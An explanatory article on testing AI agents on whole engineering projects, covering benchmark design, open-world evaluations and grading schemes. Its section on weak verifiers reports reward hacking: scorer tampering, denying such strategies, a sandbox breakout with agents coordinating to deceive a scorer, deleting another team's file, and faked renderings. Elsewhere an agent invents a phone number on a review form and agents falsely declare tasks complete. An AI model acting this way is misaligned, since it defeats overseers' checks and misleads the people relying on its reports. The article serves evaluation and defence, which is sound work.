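# Non-coding engineering tasks as tests of whether AI agents can complete end-to-end projects

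## What engineering work consists of besides writing code

Non-coding engineering tasks are the parts of an engineering project whose main product isn't software, such as placing an order with a supplier, tracing a fault on a circuit board, testing the strength of a plastic, or writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Researchers and companies have begun to give such tasks to AI agents, partly because most of the well-known tests of agents cover little besides software. A customer who orders a device needs all of the work done, because even excellent firmware can't run without parts such as a battery.

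An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser, e-mail or design software. It chooses each step after reading the result of the last, until it finishes or somebody stops it. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that a system that calls a tool, a system that pursues a goal over many steps and a system that adapts over time may all be called agents, although each needs a different kind of test. They compare OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. An agent that decides every step of a hardware build while a technician does the soldering fits Anthropic's definition well but OpenAI's only loosely. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines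 agents as models inside a control loop with memory, tools and verifiers (programs that check the output). The loop probably matters most for engineering, where much of the work is trying something, looking at what happened and correcting it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with one scoring rule, which lets evaluators compare different systems. Code-centred benchmarks use software tasks, which evaluators usually mark automatically by running tests. An end-to-end project includes all the work needed to turn a brief into a result its recipient can use, so whether it is complete depends on who the recipient is. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all designed by the company's model. According to menow.fr's *Claude a conçu trois appareils électroniques*, the prototypes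 had yet to go through electrical validation, thermal tests, antenna tuning and certification. The project was complete for an engineer who wanted a prototype on the bench, but not for a shop that wanted to sell the speakerphone.

### How a coding benchmark works

SWE-bench is among the most widely used coding benchmarks, and its design shows what a test of this kind needs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report a bug or request a feature in a short text called an issue, and a programmer responds with a proposed change to the code. The team collected about 90,000 of these changes and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also touched the project's tests. It then ran the tests before and after each change and discarded cases that would not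 install or run, or in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the model receives the issue and the repository (the project's whole folder of code) as it stood before the fix. It must return a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the evaluators then apply the patch and run two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set checks that the patch doesn't break anything else, so its tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterward. The task counts as unsolved if any test in either set fails.

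One of the tasks comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its username check accepted names ending in a line break, and the human fix replaced one symbol in the search pattern with another. Most tasks need larger changes, but the reference fixes still average only 33 lines, in one or two files. The repositories average 438,000 lines across some 3,000 files, so finding the right place to make the change is a large part of the job.

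### Four properties that make software easy to test

An agent can read the whole state of a program. For example, everything that decides whether Django accepts a username is in files the agent can open or values it can print. The evaluator can restore the same version of the repository before each attempt, so every attempt starts from the same point. Feedback takes seconds, or minutes for a big test suite, so an agent can try a repair, see it fail and try another. Tests grade the result, so no expert has to read the patch.

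Much the same list appears in writing about how to train AI systems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), asked for environments that a developer can reset, that allow a great many attempts and that reward each attempt automatically. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five conditions: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Neither list includes readable state, which matters most to someone looking for a fault because they need to know why an attempt failed.

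The overlap is to be expected because, as Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, anything precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough to train against. Wei also argues that progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. That is plausible, but Wei gives no measurement of the effect.

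Marking by tests is the least secure of the four. In 2024, OpenAI paid experts to vet SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. When it later audited 138 of those, it found serious flaws in the tests or task description of 59.4%. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the issue, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. OpenAI chose the 138 because one of its models often failed them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. But about 82 tasks were flawed, which is one in six of the 500 even if all the others are sound. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* put the share of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, at about 30%. Some of those had the opposite fault, with tests too weak to reject an incomplete repair. Although software tests can mark work wrongly, they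 are cheap to run and give the same result every time, which at least lets an auditor find the mistakes.

### A temperature logger, from brief to delivery

Take an invented product, a small battery-powered device that travels with frozen food and records the temperature. The customer wants 1,000 of them. Each must work at −20 °C and run for a year on a single cell of 1,000 milliampere-hours, which is enough charge to supply one milliampere for 1,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average current can be at most

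$$\frac{1000\ \text{mAh}}{8760\ \text{h}} \approx 0.114\ \text{mA},$$

or 114 microamperes. The real allowance is smaller, because a cell delivers less of its charge in the cold.

The design stages in the table below, from the specification to the parts list, follow Diario TI's *Claude pasa del código al hardware*, which listed them for Anthropic's three devices. A product must also go through the stages after the prototype before anyone can sell it in quantity.

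| Stage | What has to come out of it | Mainly code? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The brief as numbers: current, temperature range, accuracy, price | No |
| Circuit design | A choice of sensor, processor and cell, and a schematic of what connects to what | Partly |
| Board layout | The position of every part and the copper tracks between them | Partly |
| Enclosure | A model of the case that a manufacturer can work from | Partly |
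| Firmware | The program that runs on the device | Yes |
| Readout software | The program with which the customer downloads the records | Yes |
| Purchasing | Orders for 1,000 sets of parts, with a price and a date | No |
| Prototype and debugging | A few boards that work and keep to the current allowance | No |
| Materials and cold tests | Measurements showing that case and cell cope with −20 °C | No |
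| Certification | The test reports that the law requires for sale | No |
| Production | 1,000 assembled units, each with a passed check | No |
| Delivery | Working loggers in the customer's hands | No |

Two of the twelve stages are mainly code, but the stages differ in length, and firmware can easily take longer than the enclosure. Real projects also don't follow the stages in such a neat order. If no supplier can deliver the chosen cell in time, the engineer goes back to the circuit design, and a different cell may not fit the case.

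### Four jobs that lack some of these properties

Buying the cells requires negotiation. The buyer wants 1,000 of a type that tolerates cold, by a certain date. The supplier quotes a price, a minimum order and a lead time (the wait between order and delivery), and the two sides trade these against each other, perhaps a later date for a lower price. The state is no longer readable, because the supplier has private interests and doesn't reveal its costs or how badly it wants the order. Nobody can reset the exchange either, because the salesperson remembers the first offer. An evaluator can check that the final order stays within the budget, but only the supplier knows whether it would have accepted a lower price.

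Hardware debugging means finding out why a built device malfunctions. Suppose the first logger draws 400 microamperes, which would drain its cell in 2,500 hours, or about 104 days. The cause could be a speck of solder bridging two tracks, a voltage regulator that wastes current while the processor sleeps, or a mistake in the firmware. A programmer could print the program's state, but the engineer has to measure one point at a time with a meter or an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, and sometimes has to take a part off the board to see whether the current drops. Measurement is slow and can destroy the part. If the probe slips and shorts two pins, the board may then have two faults, and there is no saved copy to restore.

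Materials testing measures how samples of a substance behave under load, heat or cold, which helps engineers predict, for example, whether the logger's case will crack if a crate falls over in a cold store. A technician might chill a set of plastic bars, break each one with a swinging pendulum and record the energy it absorbed. The test cannot be reset exactly, because each bar can be broken only once and its replacement will differ in moisture and in small voids from the moulding. Passing a physical test is also weaker evidence that a design is sound than passing a test suite is for a software patch. If five cases out of five survive a drop, a true failure rate as high as 45% is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level.

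Unlike the logger, some projects need new mathematics. For example, a new way to compress data or steer a machine may rest on an unproved theorem. Formalisation means writing the definitions, theorem and proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. This work still offers readable state, a reset and quick feedback, and the checker is stricter than any test suite. But a checked proof may prove the wrong statement. Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee that the logger's cell never runs out, and writes a theorem that the remaining charge is never less than zero. In Lean's natural numbers, which are the whole numbers from zero upwards, 3 minus 5 is 0, so the theorem has a one-line proof and holds for every logger, including one whose cell is flat within a week. The checker correctly accepts the proof, and only a person who knows what the engineer meant would notice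 the mistake.

### "Non-coding" as a matter of degree

These jobs overlap with programming. A formal proof written in Lean is code, because Lean is a programming language. Agents also do much of the other work by writing scripts, for instance to draw a case in design software, compare quotes or fit a curve to test data.

Some companies push in this direction on purpose. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (December 2025) describes how engineers at Diode Computers, a circuit board manufacturer, write a board's circuit in a language called Zener. This turns the design into "a software problem", so a program can check the result. In one type of task, the model works out which parts a chip needs around it. The checks accept any design with, say, at least 22 microfarads of capacitance between power and ground, rather than requiring a particular capacitor. *Toward Engineering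 AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to 101 design tasks from nine fields. An answer key would not have worked because, for example, infinitely many controllers can hold a stirred tank at the right temperature. Instead, software extracts the design from the model's answer and runs it through a simulation. A design in this form again has all four properties, at least as far as the simulation can be trusted.

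Software projects also include a lot of work besides writing code. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent publish a simple iPhone app, and they were less interested in the programming than in the other steps: signing the app, putting a privacy policy on a web page, filling in Apple's forms and getting through Apple's review. Because the review depends on people at Apple, a test that includes it is hard to reset.

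A more useful question is how much of the outcome depends on things that no file contains. For Anthropic's three devices, the model produced the files for the schematics, layouts, enclosures and firmware. It had no connection to the manufacturing machines or measuring instruments, menow.fr reported, and Diode's engineers built and tested the prototypes.

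## How to set up and grade a test of an engineering project

To test whether an AI agent can take the temperature logger from the customer's brief to a working prototype, an evaluator has to choose where the agent works, how long the task is, who judges the result, how much help and money the agent gets, and how many times it tries. Two careful evaluators who choose differently could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

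### A real setting or a simulated one

In a simulated test, the supplier is a program that answers e-mails, and the logger is a model of voltages and currents. The evaluator can restart the simulation, run hundreds of copies at once and let the agent make mistakes that would be expensive in a workshop. A program can also compute the grade. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a set of electric power engineering tasks, uses a program that recomputes the physical quantities in the agent's solution and lists the limits the solution violates.

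A simulation contains only the problems that somebody thought to include. For example, a simulated circuit board has no solder bridges unless the evaluator adds them. A design that works in simulation may therefore fail once a technician builds it, and this difference between simulated and built behaviour is called the simulation gap.

A real setting includes faults such as solder bridges without the evaluator having to add them, but it also involves people who never agreed to take part. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether an agent could publish an iPhone app, they ended their rehearsals before submission to spare Apple's reviewers, and they told Apple's security team about the result four weeks before publishing it. Real settings also change. More worked solutions appear on the internet every year, so later agents may look up answers that earlier ones had to work out. For the logger,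 an evaluator might reasonably simulate the design stages and build only the boards whose designs pass.

### One long task or many short ones

An evaluator can compare agents by their average scores on many short tasks. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,301 tasks for 26 engineering programs and ran seven models on 306 of them. With Claude Opus 5, a task in a single program cost $14.10 on average. The iPhone app experiment cost about $991, which would have paid for 70 such tasks. But short tasks can't show whether an agent remembers on the ninth day what it decided on the first, or whether a drawing it made in one step is useful in the next.

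Kapoor and colleagues use the name open-world evaluation for a test on one or a few long tasks in real conditions, which evaluators judge largely by reading what the agent did. They give five criteria:

- The agent deals with live users, services or platforms, and doesn't work in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment).
- The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on each other.
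- There are few enough tasks for somebody to study each attempt closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on the agent's logs, the record of its actions and reasoning, and less on a single score.

A test doesn't have to meet all five. Anthropic had agents work inside a sandbox to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Kapoor and colleagues still count it because it was a single long task with some human help and a close reading of the result.

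Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks alone can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Benchmarks overstate it when developers train models on similar tasks. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a training platform, and test questions sometimes leak into training data. Benchmarks can also understate ability, because an agent that could do the job may get stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs off a website) or reach a limit on how often it may use a service. The C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too much to spend on each of several hundred tasks. A benchmark therefore measures average performance on a small budget, whereas Kapoor and colleagues want to know what an agent can do at its best, since abilities that now need favourable conditions may soon be common.

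They acknowledge many weaknesses in open-world evaluations. Nobody can repeat one exactly, and two groups that run similar ones may get results they can't compare. With one or two runs per agent, luck can easily matter more than any difference between agents. Judging the work takes an expert's time, and the logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments), so even a careful reading will miss things. These problems are serious for a company choosing between two agents, but they matter less for finding out whether an agent can do a job at all, because one well-documented success is enough to show that it can.

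### The first CRUX experiment

The app experiment was the first in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that Kapoor and colleagues set up to run open-world evaluations regularly. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, software that gives a model tools and keeps it working for days. They gave the agent a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and asked it to publish a simple app. Within 45 minutes the agent had written an app for breathing exercises, completed the paperwork and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later.

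Development and submission cost about $25 of the $991. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's default of 30. Partway through, without being prompted, the agent began keeping shorter notes and handing the checks to subagents, which didn't have to reread the whole history. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days, to $3 an hour.

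Kapoor and colleagues count two errors by the agent. It lost track of where it had stored the Apple account credentials and had to ask for help. It also entered a fictional phone number in Apple's review form when it could have asked for a real one, and the team discovered the fictional number only when they later reviewed the logs. The app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing, and the picture on its store page has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

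### Who grades the result

A verifier is the cheapest and most consistent grader. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, scores all work by running it, simulating it or comparing its geometry. It rules out grading by a language model because such a model may favour its own output, overlook errors in code or follow instructions hidden in the text. But a verifier checks only what its author specified. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the maintainers of the software projects in SWE-bench would reject most of the patches that pass its tests.

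An expert can notice faults that nobody listed in advance, such as a connector that a gloved hand can't reach. But evaluators who can't afford experts tend to look for substitutes. OpenAI designed its GDPval benchmark for expert graders, but published results often come from a version graded by a language model.

The recipient's verdict can miss defects, though it seems the most realistic because the recipient has to live with the result. Apple accepted an app with a dead switch and an invented phone number. Its reviewers check whether an app meets Apple's rules, not whether it is good. A logger customer might likewise accept a delivery after trying three units out of 1,000. The best arrangement is probably to have a verifier check everything measurable, have an expert examine the designs that pass, and report the recipient's decision separately.

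### Partial or all-or-nothing credit

With all-or-nothing credit, a logger that fails any requirement scores zero. This matches the customer's interest, since a logger without a working battery is useless however good its case is. But the evaluator learns little from a failure. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) argues that a pass-or-fail mark is also too coarse to separate the leading agents. *OWE-Bench* therefore has no pass mark and scores work on continuous measures such as speed, cost and geometric error. Submissions that are missing, invalid or against the rules get a fixed lowest score.

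A gated score is a compromise in which a design earns marks for quality only if it meets every hard constraint, a requirement that makes the whole result unusable if violated. Gao and colleagues use gated scores for some of their design tasks.

Partial credit can give far too rosy a picture of a whole project. Suppose the logger project has ten stages, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and success at one stage has no bearing on success at another. The chance that all ten go right is

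$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

An evaluator who averages the marks for the stages reports 90%, while the customer gets a working logger about one time in three.

An agent that checks its work does better. If it notices half of its failures and retries each of those once, with the usual 90% chance of success, the figures become

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.945 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.945^{10} \approx 0.57.$$

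If the agent noticed every failure, its success rate would rise to 99% at each stage and 90% for the whole project. Two agents with the same skill at every stage can therefore finish very different numbers of projects because one is better at noticing its own mistakes.

The 35% figure assumes that stages fail independently, but in real projects they don't, because one misunderstanding can spoil several stages. An agent that reads −20 °C as 20 °C will choose the wrong cell, the wrong plastic and the wrong test. Because such failures cluster in the same runs, more of the other runs have no failures, and the agent finishes more than 35% of its projects. It would finish 90% if all the failures fell in the same tenth of the runs, and none if each stage failed in a different tenth.

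Stages also inherit each other's results. An evaluator who tests the enclosure stage alone supplies a correct circuit board, but in a project the agent has to work with the board it designed itself, which may be slightly too wide. Success at later stages is then less likely than the separate tests suggest. If a file is missing altogether, Gao and colleagues fail every later check that depends on it. Suppose each of the ten stages needs the one before, and the agent has a 90% chance at every stage it reaches. Its average part score is then

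$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{10}}{10} \approx 0.59.$$

The same agent can therefore score 90%, 59% or 35%, depending on whether the evaluator tests the stages separately, gives partial credit for a connected project, or counts only finished projects.

The assumption about retries probably overstates the agent's chances too. An agent that misread a datasheet is likely to misread it again, and may see nothing wrong with the result. In Gao and colleagues' tests, most failed runs either hit the limit on steps or ended when the agent declared the task complete even though its files failed the checks. But some failures don't stop a project, as when the iPhone app went on sale with a broken sound switch. A stage therefore belongs in the multiplication only if its failure would make the whole project fail.

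### What help the agent may get

People stepped in five times during the App Store experiment. Four interventions were needed because of Apple's rules or faults in the setup. For example, Apple blocks simulated mouse clicks in the window where a user approves a login, and OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the agent only for the intervention over the lost credentials. They acknowledge that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgement call, and they ask evaluators to record when, why and how anyone helps so that readers can judge for themselves.

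A record of human help is more important in hardware tests, because a person usually has to do the soldering. If the agent's drawing shows a diode the wrong way round and the technician quietly corrects it, the technician has done part of the agent's debugging, and the final result won't show it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by telling technicians to build exactly what the drawing shows, so that the agent has to find the fault. The evaluator can also have them write down every question and answer.

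Counting requests for help against an agent may encourage it to invent data. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it and would count avoidable requests against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They feared that otherwise it might not ask for help even when it should. They suspect that this instruction encouraged it to invent the phone number. An evaluator could reduce this risk by penalising invented data more heavily than requests for help.

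### How many runs, and on what budget

If an agent builds a working logger in three runs out of three, it's tempting to call it reliable. But an agent with a true success rate of $p$ succeeds three times in a row with probability $p^3$. This falls to 5% at

$$p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.37,$$

so at 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. In the same way, three failures out of three are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. The table shows how slowly the evidence accumulates even if the agent never fails, and what the runs would cost at the price of the App Store experiment.

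| Successes without a failure | Lowest compatible success rate | Cost at $991 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $991 |
| 3 | 37% | $2,973 |
| 10 | 74% | $9,910 |
| 29 | 90% | $28,739 |

At $25 a run, 29 runs would cost $725, so an evaluator who finds a cheaper way to wait for Apple's decision can afford much stronger evidence. However, 29 successes with one logger would show only that the agent is reliable with that logger, so an evaluator who wants to learn about electronic products in general has to spread the runs over different products.

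The budget for each run also matters, because an agent may fail only for lack of time. Gao and colleagues limited the number of steps, and 57% of the runs on tasks that needed several programs reached the limit. Some of these might have succeeded with a higher limit. But for most types of task, failed runs took between 1.7 and 4 times as many steps as successful ones, and the agents rarely gave up on their own, which suggests that many were stuck and would have kept taking steps. An evaluator can check this by raising the limit for a sample of failed runs. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting cost alongside ability, for instance as successes per dollar. They also report that preparation for the app took about eight hours of people's time and $50 in model fees.

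### How agents exploit weak verifiers

Suppose a verifier adds up the current drawn by each part on the logger's parts list and passes any design below 114 microamperes. An agent could pass by choosing a better voltage regulator. It could also pass by leaving out the temperature sensor, which would make the logger useless. If the verifier instead takes the total from the agent's report, the agent could pass by understating it.

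Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the check without doing the job. Training is part of the cause. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts, can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked about them. Thaman built the tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) so that an agent could take shortcuts, such as skipping a checking step, inferring the answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with the code that computes the grade.

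The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for different models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

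OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are uncertain (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so small differences among the lowest rates mean little, but the gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too big to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

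Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark run by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, 11%, while Grok's was 78%. An evaluator therefore can't take either figure as the rate to expect in a hardware project. But one form of cheating would carry over easily. The Center's researchers first saw it in the Remote Labor Index, their test on real freelance jobs, when an agent used an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. In the logger project, the equivalent would be submitting a convincing picture of a case without having made a design file for it.

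The simplest of several defences is to keep the final check out of the agent's reach. *OWE-Bench* copies only the required deliverables to a separate offline machine and grades them there with a fresh copy of the checking code. However, isolation can fail. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity benchmark's sandbox in July 2026, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

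Evaluators can also grade an agent's work on cases the agent hasn't seen. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make scientific and other programs run faster. The agent can test its work as often as it likes on about two public inputs, and a hidden verifier then tests it on about four others. For an airflow simulator, the hidden inputs might be different speeds and wing angles. The verifier also checks that the output is complete, so an agent gains nothing by skipping part of the calculation.

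It is less clear how much hidden test cases help against cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this on programming problems and found that hidden tests caught little that other methods missed, whereas a language model that looked for cheating was very good at spotting clear cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also used a language model to search agents' logs, and The Decoder reported that every leading model AISI tested had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human readers and language models unreliable for this purpose, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks and automatically records when an agent uses them. This gives a reliable count, but only of the planted loopholes.

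These findings don't contradict the argument in *OWE-Bench* against using language models as graders, because finding an edited test file in a log is much easier than deciding whether a circuit is good. Another reason to use hidden cases is that a logger that works at the two temperatures in the brief's examples may fail at a third.

### Testing the verifier

Evaluators can test a verifier before relying on it by running it on work whose quality they already know. Gao and colleagues ran their verifiers on 96 reference solutions, which all passed after some repairs, and on 85 valid solutions that took a different approach, which also passed. The verifiers rejected all 21 empty submissions and all 21 reports that stated results without any design files. These tests show that the verifiers catch the simplest kinds of cheating, but they give little evidence of whether the verifiers would catch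 a complete, plausible design that is wrong.

*Beyond Executable Models* (2026), a benchmark in which agents model physical systems, uses a more demanding test of its verifier, which must fail models that run without errors but are designed not to show the required behaviour. It also notes that a finite set of test conditions can't prove a model physically correct in general.

Results can depend heavily on how deep the checks go. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) had agents add missing features to video games and graded 1,210 submissions. Of these, 64 passed every test on a single copy of the game and failed only the tests of what other players on the network would see. The team also planted faults in code to learn which ones only a full game session would reveal. A logger has similar faults. Its board can work on a bench power supply but reset itself on a cold battery cell,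 whose voltage drops whenever the processor wakes.

For the logger, a useful set of flawed designs might include one without a sensor, one that draws exactly 114 microamperes and so leaves no allowance for the charge a cell loses in the cold, and one whose case is two millimetres too short for the cell. The evaluator should check the reason for each rejection as well as the verdict, since a verifier that rejects the short case because of a misspelt file name would pass it once somebody corrected the name. The evaluator should also test a sound design with an unusual choice of parts, to check that the verifier doesn't accept only one particular solution.

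## Designing parts, circuits and buildings to a specification

Designers turn requirements into drawings, files and parts lists that somebody else can build from. The designer of the temperature logger's case first has to find the requirements, which are rarely all in one document. The customer's brief might give −20 °C and an older e-mail −10 °C, while the length of the cell is in a datasheet and the permitted plastics are in a food-safety standard. When documents disagree, the designer has to work out which applies, usually from the dates or by asking the customer.

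The designer then chooses a concept, such as a case that snaps shut or one with screws, and sizes it. Suppose the cell can be up to 50.5 mm long and the designer draws a cavity of 50.9 mm, which the moulder can hold to within 0.3 mm. Even the smallest cavity, at 50.6 mm, fits the longest cell at room temperature. But when it is 40 degrees colder, a typical plastic shrinks by about 0.18 mm over that length and the steel cell by only 0.02 mm, which leaves the cavity 0.06 mm too short. The designer can lengthen the cavity if that still leaves room for the circuit board.

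Software does much of the checking. A computer-aided design (CAD) program stores a shape as a series of steps with dimensions, so a designer who changes the length of the cavity doesn't have to redraw the case. A simulation calculates how the design will behave, for instance by dividing the case into thousands of small pieces and working out the stress in each. For the circuit board, a design-rule check compares the layout with the manufacturer's limits, such as the narrowest track it can make. After each change, the designer repeats the checks it affects. Finally, the designer issues the drawings, board files and parts list, which must all agree. If the drawing shows the new cell and the parts list still has the old one, the buyer will order 1,000 of the wrong cell.

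### From tidy problems to project folders

The 2025 benchmark EngDesign mostly tests the sizing step. Guo and colleagues put all the requirements into the prompt, which averages 779 tokens. They give partial credit, so a controller that is stable but misses some of its performance targets might earn 20 points out of 100. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, fully passed 34% of the tasks, and no model passed any of the five analog chip tasks. Those models are long out of date. *RRSI* (2026), a study of agent software that improves itself, has since used 61 of the tasks as practice material, which makes them a weaker test of any agent improved this way.

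In Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE), the agent must find the requirements in a project folder. Google and Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tests for AI, published the benchmark in October 2026. Its 85 tasks in electrical, civil, structural and mechanical engineering have an average of 61 files each, and one has 207. The files include drawings, spreadsheets, e-mails and test reports, and some are outdated revisions or irrelevant to the task.

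*PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a colleague wants a cost estimate checked against the plans before it goes to a broker. The agent has to compare a spreadsheet with three drainage sheets and a report on water levels in the drains, correct the quantities and write a memo. The correct subtotal, $1,303,717.70, is worth ten times as much credit as an item on presentation.

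Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks entirely themselves, and a language model marks the work against a list of yes-or-no criteria. When Han and colleagues had two other models mark the same work, each gave the same verdict as the usual model on more than 95% of the criteria. For the other 41 tasks, engineers wrote the brief and an agent built the project folder and the grading program. A separate agent then attempted each task, and if it did too well, the first agent made the task harder. Engineers then checked the task and often made it harder still.

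The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, scored 50.6%. It averaged 63 minutes and $17.18 per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3% at about half the cost. Opus 5.5 scored highest in civil engineering, at 69.9%, and lowest in mechanical engineering, at 40.5%. Han and colleagues give no scores for human engineers, so it is hard to tell how good these results are. The agents would probably do better on an ordinary week's work than on these tasks, which were chosen or altered to be difficult.

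### How a gated score works

On most of the 41 co-authored tasks, Han and colleagues calculate the score as

$$s = 0.4\,p + 0.6\,G\,O'.$$

Here $p$ is the share of all constraints that the design meets. $G$ is the gate, which is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. $O'$ measures how good the design is, from 0 to 1. For a task that asks for the cheapest design, the grader divides a proven lower limit on the cost of any acceptable design by the cost of the agent's design, which gives a ratio $O$. It then compares this with the ratio $O_{\text{naive}}$ for a plain design that meets the rules but that nobody has tried to make cheaper:

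$$O' = \frac{O - O_{\text{naive}}}{1 - O_{\text{naive}}},$$

with any negative result counted as 0.

In an invented example, a task has 30 constraints, a lower limit of $100,000 and a plain design that costs $160,000, so $O_{\text{naive}}$ is 0.625. The table shows what four designs would score.

| Design | Cost | Constraints met | Every hard constraint met? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | $160,000 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 40.0% |
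| Improved | $125,000 | 30 of 30 | Yes | 68.0% |
| Improved, with a documentation error | $125,000 | 29 of 30 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Cheapest, with overloaded cables | $105,000 | 29 of 30 | No | 38.7% |

Without a pass/fail gate, a score can rate an unusable design highly. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for chip design, considers a score based on the geometric mean of a chip's improvements in area, delay and power. A chip with a tenth of the area but twice the delay and power consumption would get 90.5 out of 100. A hard limit on delay would reject the chip if it were too slow for its purpose.

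But PLE's formula can give similar scores to usable and unusable designs. In the table, the scores of the plain design and the one with overloaded cables differ by only 1.3 points, although a client could build only the first. An average score of 50.6% therefore doesn't measure how many of the designs are usable.

The share of designs that pass the gate is more informative for that purpose. On the co-authored tasks, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code met 91% of the individual constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint. As with the stages of the logger project, an agent can meet nearly all the individual requirements and still deliver mostly unusable designs.

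### How one fix breaks another requirement

Engineering requirements are often coupled, meaning that a change made to satisfy one affects another. 郑 (2026), in *91% ≈ 0%？*, an article for the technology site Leiphone, gives this as the main explanation for the gap between 91% and 41.3%.

In one of PLE's tasks, the agent has to run cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers under the ceiling of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets. It finds the cabinets' positions in the floor plans, their sizes in the equipment schedules and the heights in a section drawing, and it has to resolve any conflicts between them. The routes should be short, and the grading program gives no credit if two objects collide or a row of cabinets goes without a supply.

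Suppose a cable tray runs into a sprinkler pipe, and the agent moves the tray. As 郑 points out, the cable is now longer, so the earlier calculation of its voltage drop no longer holds. With invented numbers, take a three-phase cable that carries 200 amperes at 400 volts, has a resistance of 0.32 milliohms per metre and may lose at most 3% of the voltage, or 12 volts. If it is 100 metres long, it loses about

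$$\sqrt{3} \times 200 \times 0.00032 \times 100 \approx 11.1\ \text{V}.$$

A detour of 10 metres around the sprinkler pipe raises the loss to 12.2 volts, which is over the limit. The agent could reduce the loss to 9.1 volts by choosing a thicker cable with a resistance of 0.24 milliohms per metre, but that cable costs more, weighs more and takes up more of the tray. If the tray then has to be wider, it may come too close to the sprinkler pipe again.

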